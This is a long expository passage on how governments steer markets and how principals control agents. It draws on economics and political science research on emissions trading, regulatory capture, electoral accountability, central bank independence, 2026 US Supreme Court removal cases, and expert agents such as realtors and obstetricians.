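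Suppose a regulator expects the marginal cost and marginal benefit of cutting pollution to both be $100 a tonne when companies cut 50,000 tonnes. Each further thousand tonnes raises the marginal cost by $3 and lowers the marginal benefit by $1, so C″ is 3 and B″ is −1. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $30 higher or lower than she expects, so σ² is 900. Then Δ = 900 × (−1 + 3)/(2 × 9) = 100. Quantities are in thousands of tonnes, so setting a price is better than setting a quantity by $100,000 on average.

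If costs turn out to be high, the ideal cut is 42,500 tonnes. A limit would still force companies to cut 50,000, which is 7,500 too many. With a tax of $100, they would cut 40,000, which is only 2,500 too few. The limit wastes $112,500 and the tax $12,500. If costs turn out to be low, the errors are the same size in the other direction.

If the marginal benefit falls by $6 instead of $1 for each extra thousand tonnes, Δ becomes −150 and the limit is better by $150,000. Setting a quantity is safer than setting a price when a small miss does great damage. Weitzman's example is an emergency airlift, where planners would order the flights they need rather than offer a price and rely on it to bring the right number of planes. Another example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level.

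For climate change, a price on emissions seems to work better than a cap, at least in the short run. The damage depends on carbon dioxide that has built up over many decades, so the harm from one more tonne hardly depends on how much the world emits this year. That would change if the climate were close to a threshold.

Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects both methods equally unless benefits and costs tend to move together. A price has an advantage when there are many companies with different costs, because those that can clean up cheaply will clean up more. A government can get some of this advantage with a limit by issuing permits up to that limit and letting companies trade them.

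### What emissions trading achieved

The United States tried this on a large scale with sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. A 1990 law capped emissions from power stations and gave the stations permits, each allowing one ton. A station that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. Monitors in the chimneys recorded each station's emissions, and a station that exceeded its permits was fined $2,000 a ton, many times the usual price of a permit. Emissions fell by about 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal-fired stations generated more electricity.

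In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency expected the full programme to cost about $6 billion a year. Later estimates mostly put the cost between $1 billion and $3 billion. Trading was not the only reason for the difference. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) attribute a substantial part of the saving to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap to carry east. Nobody had expected deregulation to have this effect. Still, the rules left power stations free to use that coal, whereas an order to fit filters would have made them pay for filters anyway.

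The programme also had a serious flaw. One permit covered a ton of sulphur emitted anywhere, although a ton near Pittsburgh does more harm than a ton in Wyoming. In *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), Ron Chan and colleagues estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard. But it also moved permits from western power stations to eastern ones, which had more people living downwind, and they estimated that this made the health damage $2.4 billion higher than if each station had kept to its own permits. Using the same permit everywhere spared the state the planner's problem of tracking every good in every place, but it harmed the health of people in the east.

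The cap still did far more good than harm. The government had aimed to save lakes and forests, but most of the benefit was fewer deaths from breathing fine particles. The market collapsed after court decisions and new regulations made the permits nearly worthless, though emissions kept falling under the new rules.

The evidence on carbon pricing is broader. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. Each study compared emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the policy. At least 17 of the policies reduced emissions, by 5–21%. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowers the range to 4–15%.

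Most of these prices were low, so the results are encouraging for the method, but limiting climate change will take far larger cuts. The studies also provide little evidence of how much further emissions would fall if prices rose, which is what a government most needs to know.

When the European Union's emissions trading scheme began, governments issued permits partly on the basis of companies' own forecasts, which were too high, and by 2007 a permit cost almost nothing. Soviet planners had also relied on inaccurate figures from the enterprises they managed. But the European Union could correct the problem without redesigning any factories. It issued fewer permits and later began withdrawing surplus ones, and the price recovered.

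### Harms without a price

A tax can guide a market only after somebody has noticed the harm and persuaded the government to tax it. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Scientists warned almost at once that it could poison the public, but the government did not start forcing refiners to reduce the lead until the 1970s. Carbon prices still covered only about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025.

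Voters can also reject a price. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. Economists may regret these decisions, but both are examples of collective control, because people who disliked a rule got rid of it.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, banks took risks whose losses would fall mostly on others. Some American investment banks had about $40 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets could ruin them. Each bank considered what its failure would cost its shareholders, but had little reason to consider the harm to the banks that had lent to it or to the workers who would lose their jobs in a recession.

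Regulators had rules about risk but relied heavily on private agencies to measure it. A high rating on a mortgage security let a bank that held it keep less capital. Agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the added problem that the banks that created the securities paid the agencies to rate them.

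Some risks lay outside the rules. A law passed in 2000 left most privately negotiated derivatives unregulated, and the insurer AIG used them to guarantee hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without setting aside enough to pay. The official American inquiry concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. The Federal Reserve, for example, had been able to ban reckless mortgage lending since 1994 but had not used that power effectively.

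Inquiries tend to find that disasters were avoidable, so a comparison with Canada is more convincing. Its banks operated in the same world economy, but their regulator generally limited them to $20 of assets per dollar of capital, and mortgage lending was more cautious. No Canadian bank failed or needed the government to buy its shares, although the government bought about C$69 billion of mortgages from the banks to keep them lending.

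### Competition between governments

A market can also be larger than the state trying to steer it. If smoke does $50 of damage a tonne and 80% of that damage falls across the border, a government that cares only about its own residents will charge polluters $10 a tonne. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that his rule for choosing between setting a price and setting a quantity can still hold when governments act strategically. But each government applies the rule to its own costs and benefits, so it still ignores the damage across the border.

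Companies can also move abroad, or threaten to. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 24% in the early 2020s, partly because countries competed for investment. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a 15% minimum, but in 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from central parts of the deal. Border charges are easier to maintain because they don't require every country's consent. Since 2026 the European Union has charged importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, so companies gain less by moving production elsewhere.

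### Companies that write their own rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million households $1 a year and gives ten companies $1 million each. The companies have good reason to hire lobbyists, but each household has too little at stake even to read the rule. Economists call the result regulatory capture. The shareholders in the previous section face the same problem on a smaller scale.

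Stigler's own tests, on truck weight limits and occupational licensing, gave mixed results. His theory also has trouble explaining why the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and railways between 1978 and 1980, despite strong opposition from established airlines and truckers whom the old rules had protected from competition. Capture seems to be common, but this deregulation suggests that it can be reversed.

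Later research has measured some of what lobbying achieves:

- Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had apparently been paying for access as well as expertise.
- In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), Deniz Igan and colleagues found that lenders who lobbied most on mortgage rules made riskier loans before 2008 and did worse in the crisis. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the bad loans, since reckless lenders may simply have had more reason to lobby.
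- Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), estimated that lobbying reduced the chance of an American carbon-trading law in 2009 and 2010 by 13 percentage points. Companies lobbied on both sides, but those that expected to lose were more effective.

If AI does make companies larger, capture could get worse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic concentration increases the capacity to lobby, and that companies whose AI systems summarise the news would also influence public debate.

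### Weak rules or weak states?

Governments can steer markets despite these failures. Power stations, banks and refiners all changed what they did when a government measured the harm, limited or charged for it, and enforced the rule. Canada's banks responded to such rules even though they were as keen on profit as America's. The sulphur programme could measure emissions because every chimney had a monitor, but nobody outside AIG had a clear view of its guarantees.

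Steering by rules can fail even when the state is very capable. No government can tax a harm that nobody has discovered, or a factory in another country. Rules also tend to take effect only after people have been hurt. But the advantage of steering over planning is that the state has to get only a few numbers roughly right, and can change them when they turn out to be wrong.

The companies that have to pay have a lot of money at stake in those few numbers, so it matters who sets them. Weitzman noted that if an executive agency sets prices and a legislature sets quantities, the agency will be more flexible but may also be more likely to give in to special interests. A government can protect the agency's officials from that pressure by making them hard to dismiss, but this also makes them less accountable to voters.

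## How far do citizens control the state?

Voters are several steps removed from the officials who set a pollution limit. In a parliamentary system, voters elect legislators, who choose the government and can bring it down, and ministers direct the officials. In a presidential system such as America's, voters elect the legislature and the chief executive separately, but these politicians still stand between voters and officials. Officials get their authority from voters through elected politicians, but have most of the relevant knowledge themselves. A drug agency's chief scientist may have studied side effects for twenty years, while her minister may have had the job for eighteen months and few voters could name the agency.

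### Amateurs and experts

Max Weber described this gap in *Economy and Society* (1922). He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is always like an amateur facing an expert. He thought this was true of kings, parliaments and even a whole people with the power to dismiss its officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered the abolition of serfdom, but according to Weber his officials ignored the orders because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials also protect their advantage through secrecy, and they prefer a parliament that knows little. Weber thought that only businesses know more than officials, each within its own field, which fits what happened with DuPont.

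Weber thought some control was possible. In 1918 he argued that German parliamentary committees should be able to summon and cross-examine officials, partly because this would teach legislators how government works. He also believed that a good official takes pride in carrying out orders he disagrees with. Such an official does roughly what his superiors want, so his greater knowledge does little harm. But people without his expertise can't easily tell him apart from an official who quietly ignores orders.

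### Judging by results

Voters can avoid some of this difficulty by ignoring what politicians know and looking only at results. John Ferejohn modelled this in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986).

In a simplified model, a mayor's results equal her effort multiplied by local conditions, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (ideal). She can see the conditions but the voters can't. Another term is worth 100 units of effort to her. If voters re-elect her only when her results reach 50, she needs to put in 50 units divided by the conditions, which is worth it when conditions are 0.5 or better. She therefore delivers 50 half the time and makes no effort the other half, so her results average 25.

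Both stricter and looser standards lower the average. If voters demand 80, the mayor tries only a fifth of the time, and if they demand 20, she usually succeeds, but the average is 16 either way. Voters who could see the conditions would ask for more in good times and less in bad, and would get an average of 50. Actual voters can't see the conditions, so they get only half of that, but without a standard the mayor would do nothing.

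The voters in the model have to judge the mayor by the same standard. Ferejohn showed that if voters look only at what they personally received, the mayor can play them off against one another. She needs only a majority, so she can favour whichever groups ask for least, and the others lower their demands to avoid being left out. Voters keep more control if they judge her on how the whole town has done.

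Voters also have to carry out their threat to remove a politician who performs badly. In Ferejohn's model they lose nothing by doing so, because all politicians are alike and the replacement will therefore be no worse. James Fearon pointed out in 1999 that real politicians differ. Voters who think a mayor is more honest than her challenger will want to keep her even after a bad term, and if she knows this, she has less reason to work.

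Brazil provides a test because its mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could run again stole or misused 27% less federal money than mayors who could not. The economists tried to account for differences in experience between first-term and second-term mayors.

Judging politicians by results works badly when the results come late or when good work leaves nothing to see. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The voters were disciplining politicians, but in a way that encouraged them to spend after disasters rather than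 before.

### Inspections and complaints

Elections are too infrequent and too crude to govern what thousands of officials do. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways a legislature can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, challenge them and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

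Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 100 wrong, and a committee has time to check 500. If it picks them at random, it will find about five of the mistakes. If half the victims complain, along with 400 people who have no good case, the committee can check all 450 complaints and find 50 mistakes, because the victims have told it where to look.

Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it rarely patrolled, meaning that it rarely looked for agencies' violations itself. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had sensibly chosen to rely on alarms, or complaints from citizens and interest groups, which take less of their time and direct them to the violations their supporters care about. Their argument was mainly theoretical. Joel Aberbach later found that the share of committee days Congress spent on oversight roughly tripled between 1961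 and 1983, so legislators evidently saw a use for patrols as well.

Oversight that relies on complaints misses harms that people don't notice. DuPont's neighbours could not complain about a chemical they had never heard of. A trade association with lawyers will also complain sooner and louder than a scattered group of patients, which can lead to regulatory capture even if no official is corrupt.

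Monitoring officials closely can also make them less effective. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, covers more than 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. Organisations that gave officials noticeably more autonomy completed 18% more of their projects, while those that relied noticeably more on incentives and monitoring completed 14% fewer. Agencies with unreliable staff may monitor them more, so the lower completion rate could be partly due to the staff rather than the monitoring.

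Courts and newspapers also respond when someone raises an alarm. Since 1946 American agencies have generally had to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down. The judge checks whether the agency followed the law and gave reasons that fit its evidence, which is easier than working out, for example, how much of a chemical is safe. But an agency can write good reasons for a decision it made on other grounds. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2002 that Indian state governments gave out more food after a bad harvest where more people read newspapers.

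### What audits did in Brazil

Brazil has run the best-known test of whether information helps voters. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to find out what had happened to their federal grants. It published the auditors' reports and gave them to the media.

Because of the lottery, some municipalities were audited before the October 2004 elections and others just after. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) uses this timing to compare mayors with equally bad reports whose voters did or did not know about them. When auditors had found two corrupt violations, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. In places with a local radio station, the drop was about 11 points. In those places, the audit helped the mayor if it found nothing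 wrong.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), the two economists and Eric Avis asked whether audits changed how mayors behaved. The lottery had by then picked some municipalities more than once, so they compared places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action against the mayor about 20% more likely. They attributed some of the reduction to mayors' fear of voters, but most of it to fear of the courts and other consequences outside elections.

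### Leaflets that changed nothing

Other researchers tried to repeat the effect on voters with cheaper methods. In the Metaketa project, independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries, including Benin, Mexico and Uganda, and agreed in advance how they would measure and combine the results. All but one trial, in India, went ahead. Shortly before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters information about how their politicians had performed, in leaflets, videos or text messages. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on average across the trials, neither good news nor bad news had a detectable effect on how people voted or whether they voted.

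In the most revealing trial, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo told voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco whether official auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. People turned sharply against an imaginary mayor with rejected accounts when the researchers described one, but the news about their real mayor did not change how they voted. Other concerns, such as jobs, health care or loyalty to a local family, mattered more to them at the polls.

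Metaketa is much stronger evidence about leaflets than any single study, because the teams committed to publishing even a null result. It doesn't contradict the 2008 findings outright. A leaflet reaches one household a few weeks before the vote, and the reader can't tell whether her neighbours have seen it, whereas a radio station reaches the whole town, and the mayor's opponents can repeat the story for months. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to strengthen democracy just by giving voters more facts.

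### Whose wishes does policy follow?

Even if voters can punish corruption, they may have little influence over policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at middle incomes and at the 90th percentile, counted the major interest groups for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

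Average citizens' views predicted policy fairly well when Gilens and Page considered them alone. Once they included affluent people and interest groups, the effect of average citizens' views fell almost to zero. A policy change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

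The main reply is that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the proposals, about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, a gap that small could easily be chance. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that when two groups' opinions move together closely, the statistical method can attribute nearly all the influence to one group even if they share it.

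Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this reply. They called it "democracy by coincidence" when ordinary citizens get what they want only when richer people also want it. Pettit would presumably agree, since influence that depends on somebody else's goodwill is not control. But the near-even split on the 185 disputed proposals suggests that the rich are not in sole control either. The data give more support to the modest conclusion that middle-income Americans have too little influence for their numbers than to the claim that they have none.

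A less famous result may matter more. Even when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time. American institutions make it hard for any group to change policy, as critics of divided powers complain. The proposals came from opinion polls, so the data leave out the obscure rules that pollsters never ask about, where citizens probably have the least influence.

### Why hand interest rates to officials?

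Voters sometimes gain by giving up control. In most rich countries, a central bank sets interest rates and elected politicians cannot overrule it. Kenneth Rogoff gave the classic argument for this in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985).

Suppose output rises one point above normal for every point of unexpected inflation. The government wants output two points above normal, and it dislikes inflation and missing this target equally, so it minimizes the sum of the squares of inflation and the gap from the target. If everyone expects no inflation, the government does best by creating 1% inflation, which raises output by one point. But people can work this out, so they expect inflation and build it into wages, and the government then needs more inflation to surprise them. This stops only when people expect 2%. The government then no longer gains from a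 surprise, so the country has 2% inflation and no extra output.

A promise of zero inflation won't help, because the government will want to break it as soon as people believe it. Rogoff's solution is to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than society does. She must still care about it to some extent, because she ought to soften shocks to the economy. In the table, these shocks have a standard deviation of two points.

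| Weight the banker gives to output | Average inflation | Share of each shock that hits output | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society) | 2% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 77% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 8.0 |

Unlike the landowner with the flood wall, who did best with an engineer who shared her aims, the principal here does better with a banker who doesn't share hers, because her own aims tempt her to make a promise she can't keep. The arrangement works only if she can't dismiss the banker for being unhelpful just before an election.

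The evidence mostly favors independent central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. But countries whose citizens hate inflation may also be the ones that choose independent banks, so citizens' attitudes may explain some of the lower inflation. Thomas Drechsel estimated the effects of political pressure on the Federal Reserve, using records of presidents' meetings with its officials and Richard Nixon's pressure on it before the 1972 election. He found that such pressure raised prices for years without raising output.

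Making a central bank independent need not remove collective control. Since 1997 the British government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. Parliament can change the target, rewrite the law or take the power back. Citizens keep control of the aim and give up only the month-to-month decisions, which they were likely to get wrong.

### Who may dismiss the head of an agency?

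The United States gave the same protection to dozens of other agencies, but most of that protection ended in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

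In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overturned a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion relies on a chain of dependence in which officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people, so when things go badly voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency free of the president is still subject to politics, since it tends to become more obedient to Congress.

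Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should depend on expertise and judgment, not only on who is in office. She quoted the 1935 court's remark that someone who holds a job at another's pleasure can't be relied on to stay independent of them. Congress had created protected commissions since 1887, with the cooperation of presidents from both parties.

Roberts is right that voters can't judge results if they don't know who produced them. Ferejohn's mayor would have had less reason to work hard if she could have blamed a commission. But a voter gets one vote for president every four years, and it has to cover war, taxes and immigration as well as the roughly 80 statutes the FTC enforces. Few people will choose a president by his record on mergers. A president in his second term can't run again, and the Brazilian mayors show how that can weaken voters' control. The ruling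 therefore gives the president much more control over officials but hardly increases voters' control over the president.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions for any reason. Congress could still take powers away from an agency, or require a minimum number of members to be present before the agency acts. A minimum of four at the FTC would force the president to keep at least one commissioner from outside his party, though he could look for an independent who agrees with him. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced his new power, so Congress might need two thirds of both houses to override him.

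The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for them, though other precedents still protect them. Evidence from Brazil again suggests that political turnover among staff can harm public services. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. A change of party led to more head teachers and other school staff being replaced, and pupils' test scores fell.

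### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the court treated the central bank differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over claims that she made false statements on mortgage applications, which she denies. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) let her stay in office, by five votes to four, while her case continues. A president can remove a governor only for cause, and must first tell her the evidence and let her respond. The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause, reasoning that otherwise a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext and governors would vote with that risk in mind. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) reports that the day's rulings gave the White House more influence over many economic rules but not, for now, over interest rates.

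The justices based the exception on history, since the country's first national banks were also independent of the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and Sotomayor had asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Rogoff's argument is a better reason than history, but it also covers more agencies. For example, a regulator who promises investors a fair price for electricity will be tempted to cut that price once they have built the power station, and investors who expect this won't build.

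The protection is also weaker than it sounds. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out that the court declined to define cause fully. In September 2026 the Fed, under a chairman Trump had appointed, raised interest rates although Trump wanted them lower. In October Trump opened a new inquiry into Cook, with a closed White House hearing set for 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Her lawyer objected that one of the three committee members had already suggested there were grounds to dismiss her, and said she would be in Europe that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Fed Reserve Governor Lisa Cook’s lawyer denounces Trump’s latest firing bid*. A right to a hearing protects an official much less if the person who wants the dismissal chooses the panel, so a lot depends on whether judges are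 willing to question the panel's findings.

### States that escaped control

Some governments have freed themselves from every check at once. A legislature's power to reverse a government's decisions doesn't protect citizens if the legislature gives up that power under threat. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it. The government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and Nazi stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote.

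Peru's government in the 1990s kept the country's elections, courts and newspapers but bribed politicians, judges and the press to do as it wished. Its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, filmed himself handing out the bribes and kept receipts. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to find out which checks he feared most. A typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times larger than one to a politician, and judges received even less. His fear of television seems to have been justified, because in September 2000 a small cable channel he had not bribed broadcast one of the films, and the government collapsed within weeks.

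A state without checks can also lose the knowledge that made it capable. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the real figure, because it was dangerous to report less than their superiors wanted. The government took grain from the countryside based on these figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger early and governments that ignore it lose elections.

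### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state's capacity and society's power to restrain it stay roughly in balance. A state that is much stronger than society escapes its control and becomes despotic. If society is much stronger, the state can't enforce laws or build roads, and people live under the rule of clans and custom. In the corridor between these extremes, the state and society push each other to grow stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

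They argue that the two sides invest in strength to win disputes with each other. When the sides are about equal, a little extra effort can decide who wins, so both keep investing. When one is far ahead, the other gives up, and the leader can relax too. A restrained state therefore ends up more capable than a despotic one. For example, citizens who can check the tax office will accept a larger tax office.

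This theory suggests that control and ability can support each other. It is hard to test because nobody can measure the power of society and the power of the state on the same scale, so researchers can easily end up deciding whether a country was in the corridor by looking at how it turned out. Singapore has had one of the world's most effective governments for decades under a single dominant party, and defenders of the theory have to treat it as an exception or predict that it won't last.

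Francis Fukuyama holds that the order in which a country builds its state and its democracy matters more than the balance between state and society. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that countries which built a professional civil service before they gave everyone the vote, as Prussia did, kept that civil service. In countries that expanded the vote first, such as Greece and the United States, politicians handed out government jobs to their supporters, and Americans needed decades to undo the damage. South Korea and Taiwan also built strong states under dictators and became democracies later. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that a country may enter the corridor from the despotic side, but then the power of the state and the power of society did not grow together for most of that time.

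A strong society may not defend liberty either. *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, uses counts of clubs in 229 German towns in the 1920s, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations. The Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with more clubs per head, because its activists could meet people through them. The link was weaker in Prussia, which had a stable democratic government for most of the period.

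## Does control weaken as the controlled party becomes more capable?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, the state and the society that restrains it grow stronger together. But an agent can also become more capable while the principal does not. Wide gaps of this kind are already common. Most people who sell a house or have a baby depend on someone who knows far more about it than they do, and economists have measured how much they lose as a result.

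### Experts and their own interests

In the US, a home seller's agent has usually kept about 1.5% of the sale price, after sharing a 6% commission with the buyer's agent and their two firms. If she waits for an offer that is $10,000 higher, the owner gets $9,400 of it and she gets $150, so she has good reason to tell him that a quick, low offer is the best he will get.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real-estate agents' sales of their own homes with sales of other people's. They used nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago area, about 3,300 of them by agents selling their own homes. After adjusting for the recorded features of each house, they found that agents' homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The difference was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, such as on streets where the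 houses varied and neighbours' sales were a poor guide to price.

Agents' own houses may also be nicer in ways that sales records miss. Levitt and Syverson acknowledged this, and it could make the 3.7% too high. But a nicer house shouldn't take longer to sell, so the extra days on the market suggest that agents wait for a better offer when they keep the proceeds.

On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. The loss stays at about this level partly because the owner has to approve the sale and has some idea of what the neighbours' houses sold for. The agent also gains little from the lower price, since she saves only some work and about a week of waiting, while the buyer gets the $11,100.

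Obstetricians can influence their patients in a similar way. American obstetricians are usually paid per treatment. They earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and the surgery tends to take less time. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, studied what happens when the patient is a doctor. They matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors, and compared 3,286 doctors having their first child with about 579,000 other mothers from families with at least one graduate parent.

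About 15% of the births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer. Most doctors there receive a salary, and the insurer bears the cost of surgery, so the financial incentives favour vaginal births. The table gives the unadjusted share of mothers who had a caesarean.

| | Ordinary hospitals | Insurer-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mother is a doctor | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Other mothers | 29.1% | 26.1% |

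After adjusting for health and background, Johnson and Rehavi found that doctors giving birth in ordinary hospitals were about 7% less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. The whole difference came from decisions made after labour began, when a patient has no time to get a second opinion. Other mothers' adjusted rate was almost five percentage points lower in insurer-owned hospitals than in ordinary ones, while doctors' adjusted rate was about the same in both. Only 520 of the doctors gave birth in an insurer-owned hospital, so the comparison for doctors is fairly rough.

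In Texas records that listed mothers' specialities, doctors whose work was relevant to childbirth had a caesarean rate about four percentage points below other mothers', compared with one point for doctors in unrelated fields. This difference suggests that obstetricians weren't just treating colleagues with more respect. Doctors also had fewer infections and slightly lower hospital bills, so they don't seem to have avoided surgery by taking more risks.

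### Why the losses stay small

Johnson and Rehavi's model gives a reason why obstetricians don't operate on everybody. An obstetrician can't be sure which patients understand their own condition, and one who does will refuse bad advice and resent it. Let p be the chance that a patient understands, and π the extra profit from a caesarean, measured on the same scale as her resentment. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients who fall short of the medical threshold by up to:

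(1 − p)π/(2p)

If half of all patients can judge the advice, the shortfall is at most 0.5π, so only close calls are decided wrongly. The limit rises to 4.5π if one in ten can, and to 49.5π if one in a hundred can. Patients who can judge the advice protect those who cannot, but this protection disappears quickly as they become rarer. Real obstetricians also care about their patients, so they would probably stop well short of these limits.

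Knowledge sometimes helps less than it did in the delivery room. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) compared doctors who were patients with other patients, across a range of treatments with clear guidelines. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get recommended care and avoid wasteful care, and not in every case. The data came from ten years of the American military's health system, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, quotes the economists' suggestion that even patients who know nearly everything still defer to the doctor treating them. If so, a principal can have the right and the knowledge to decide and still leave the decision to her agent.

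### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority passes to whoever has the information. A boss who knows nothing about a proposal will usually approve it if she trusts her subordinate enough, because her alternatives are to do nothing or to choose blindly.

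Suppose a director wants one new project in each department. Her ideal project is worth 100 to her, the manager's favourite is worth 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she learns about the options, she picks her ideal. If she doesn't and the manager has found his favourite, she approves that. He won't work hard on proposals that she is likely to replace, so let his chance of finding his favourite equal her chance of not learning about the options. She has enough time for an 80% chance of learning about the options in one department, a 40% chance in each of two, and so on.

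| Departments | Director's choice goes ahead | Manager's choice goes ahead | No project | Average value to director of each department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 82 |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 62 |
| 4 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 58 |
| 8 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 59 |

With eight departments, each manager finds a project 90% of the time, up from 20%, and usually gets his way. The director has the same rights as before but no longer makes most of the decisions. She may still be content, since eight departments bring her about 470 in total, compared with 82 from one.

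How this affects her depends on how far the managers share her aims. If their favourite projects were worth 95 to her, moving from one department to eight would raise the average value of each from 84 to 87. If they were worth 10, the average would fall from 80 to 18.

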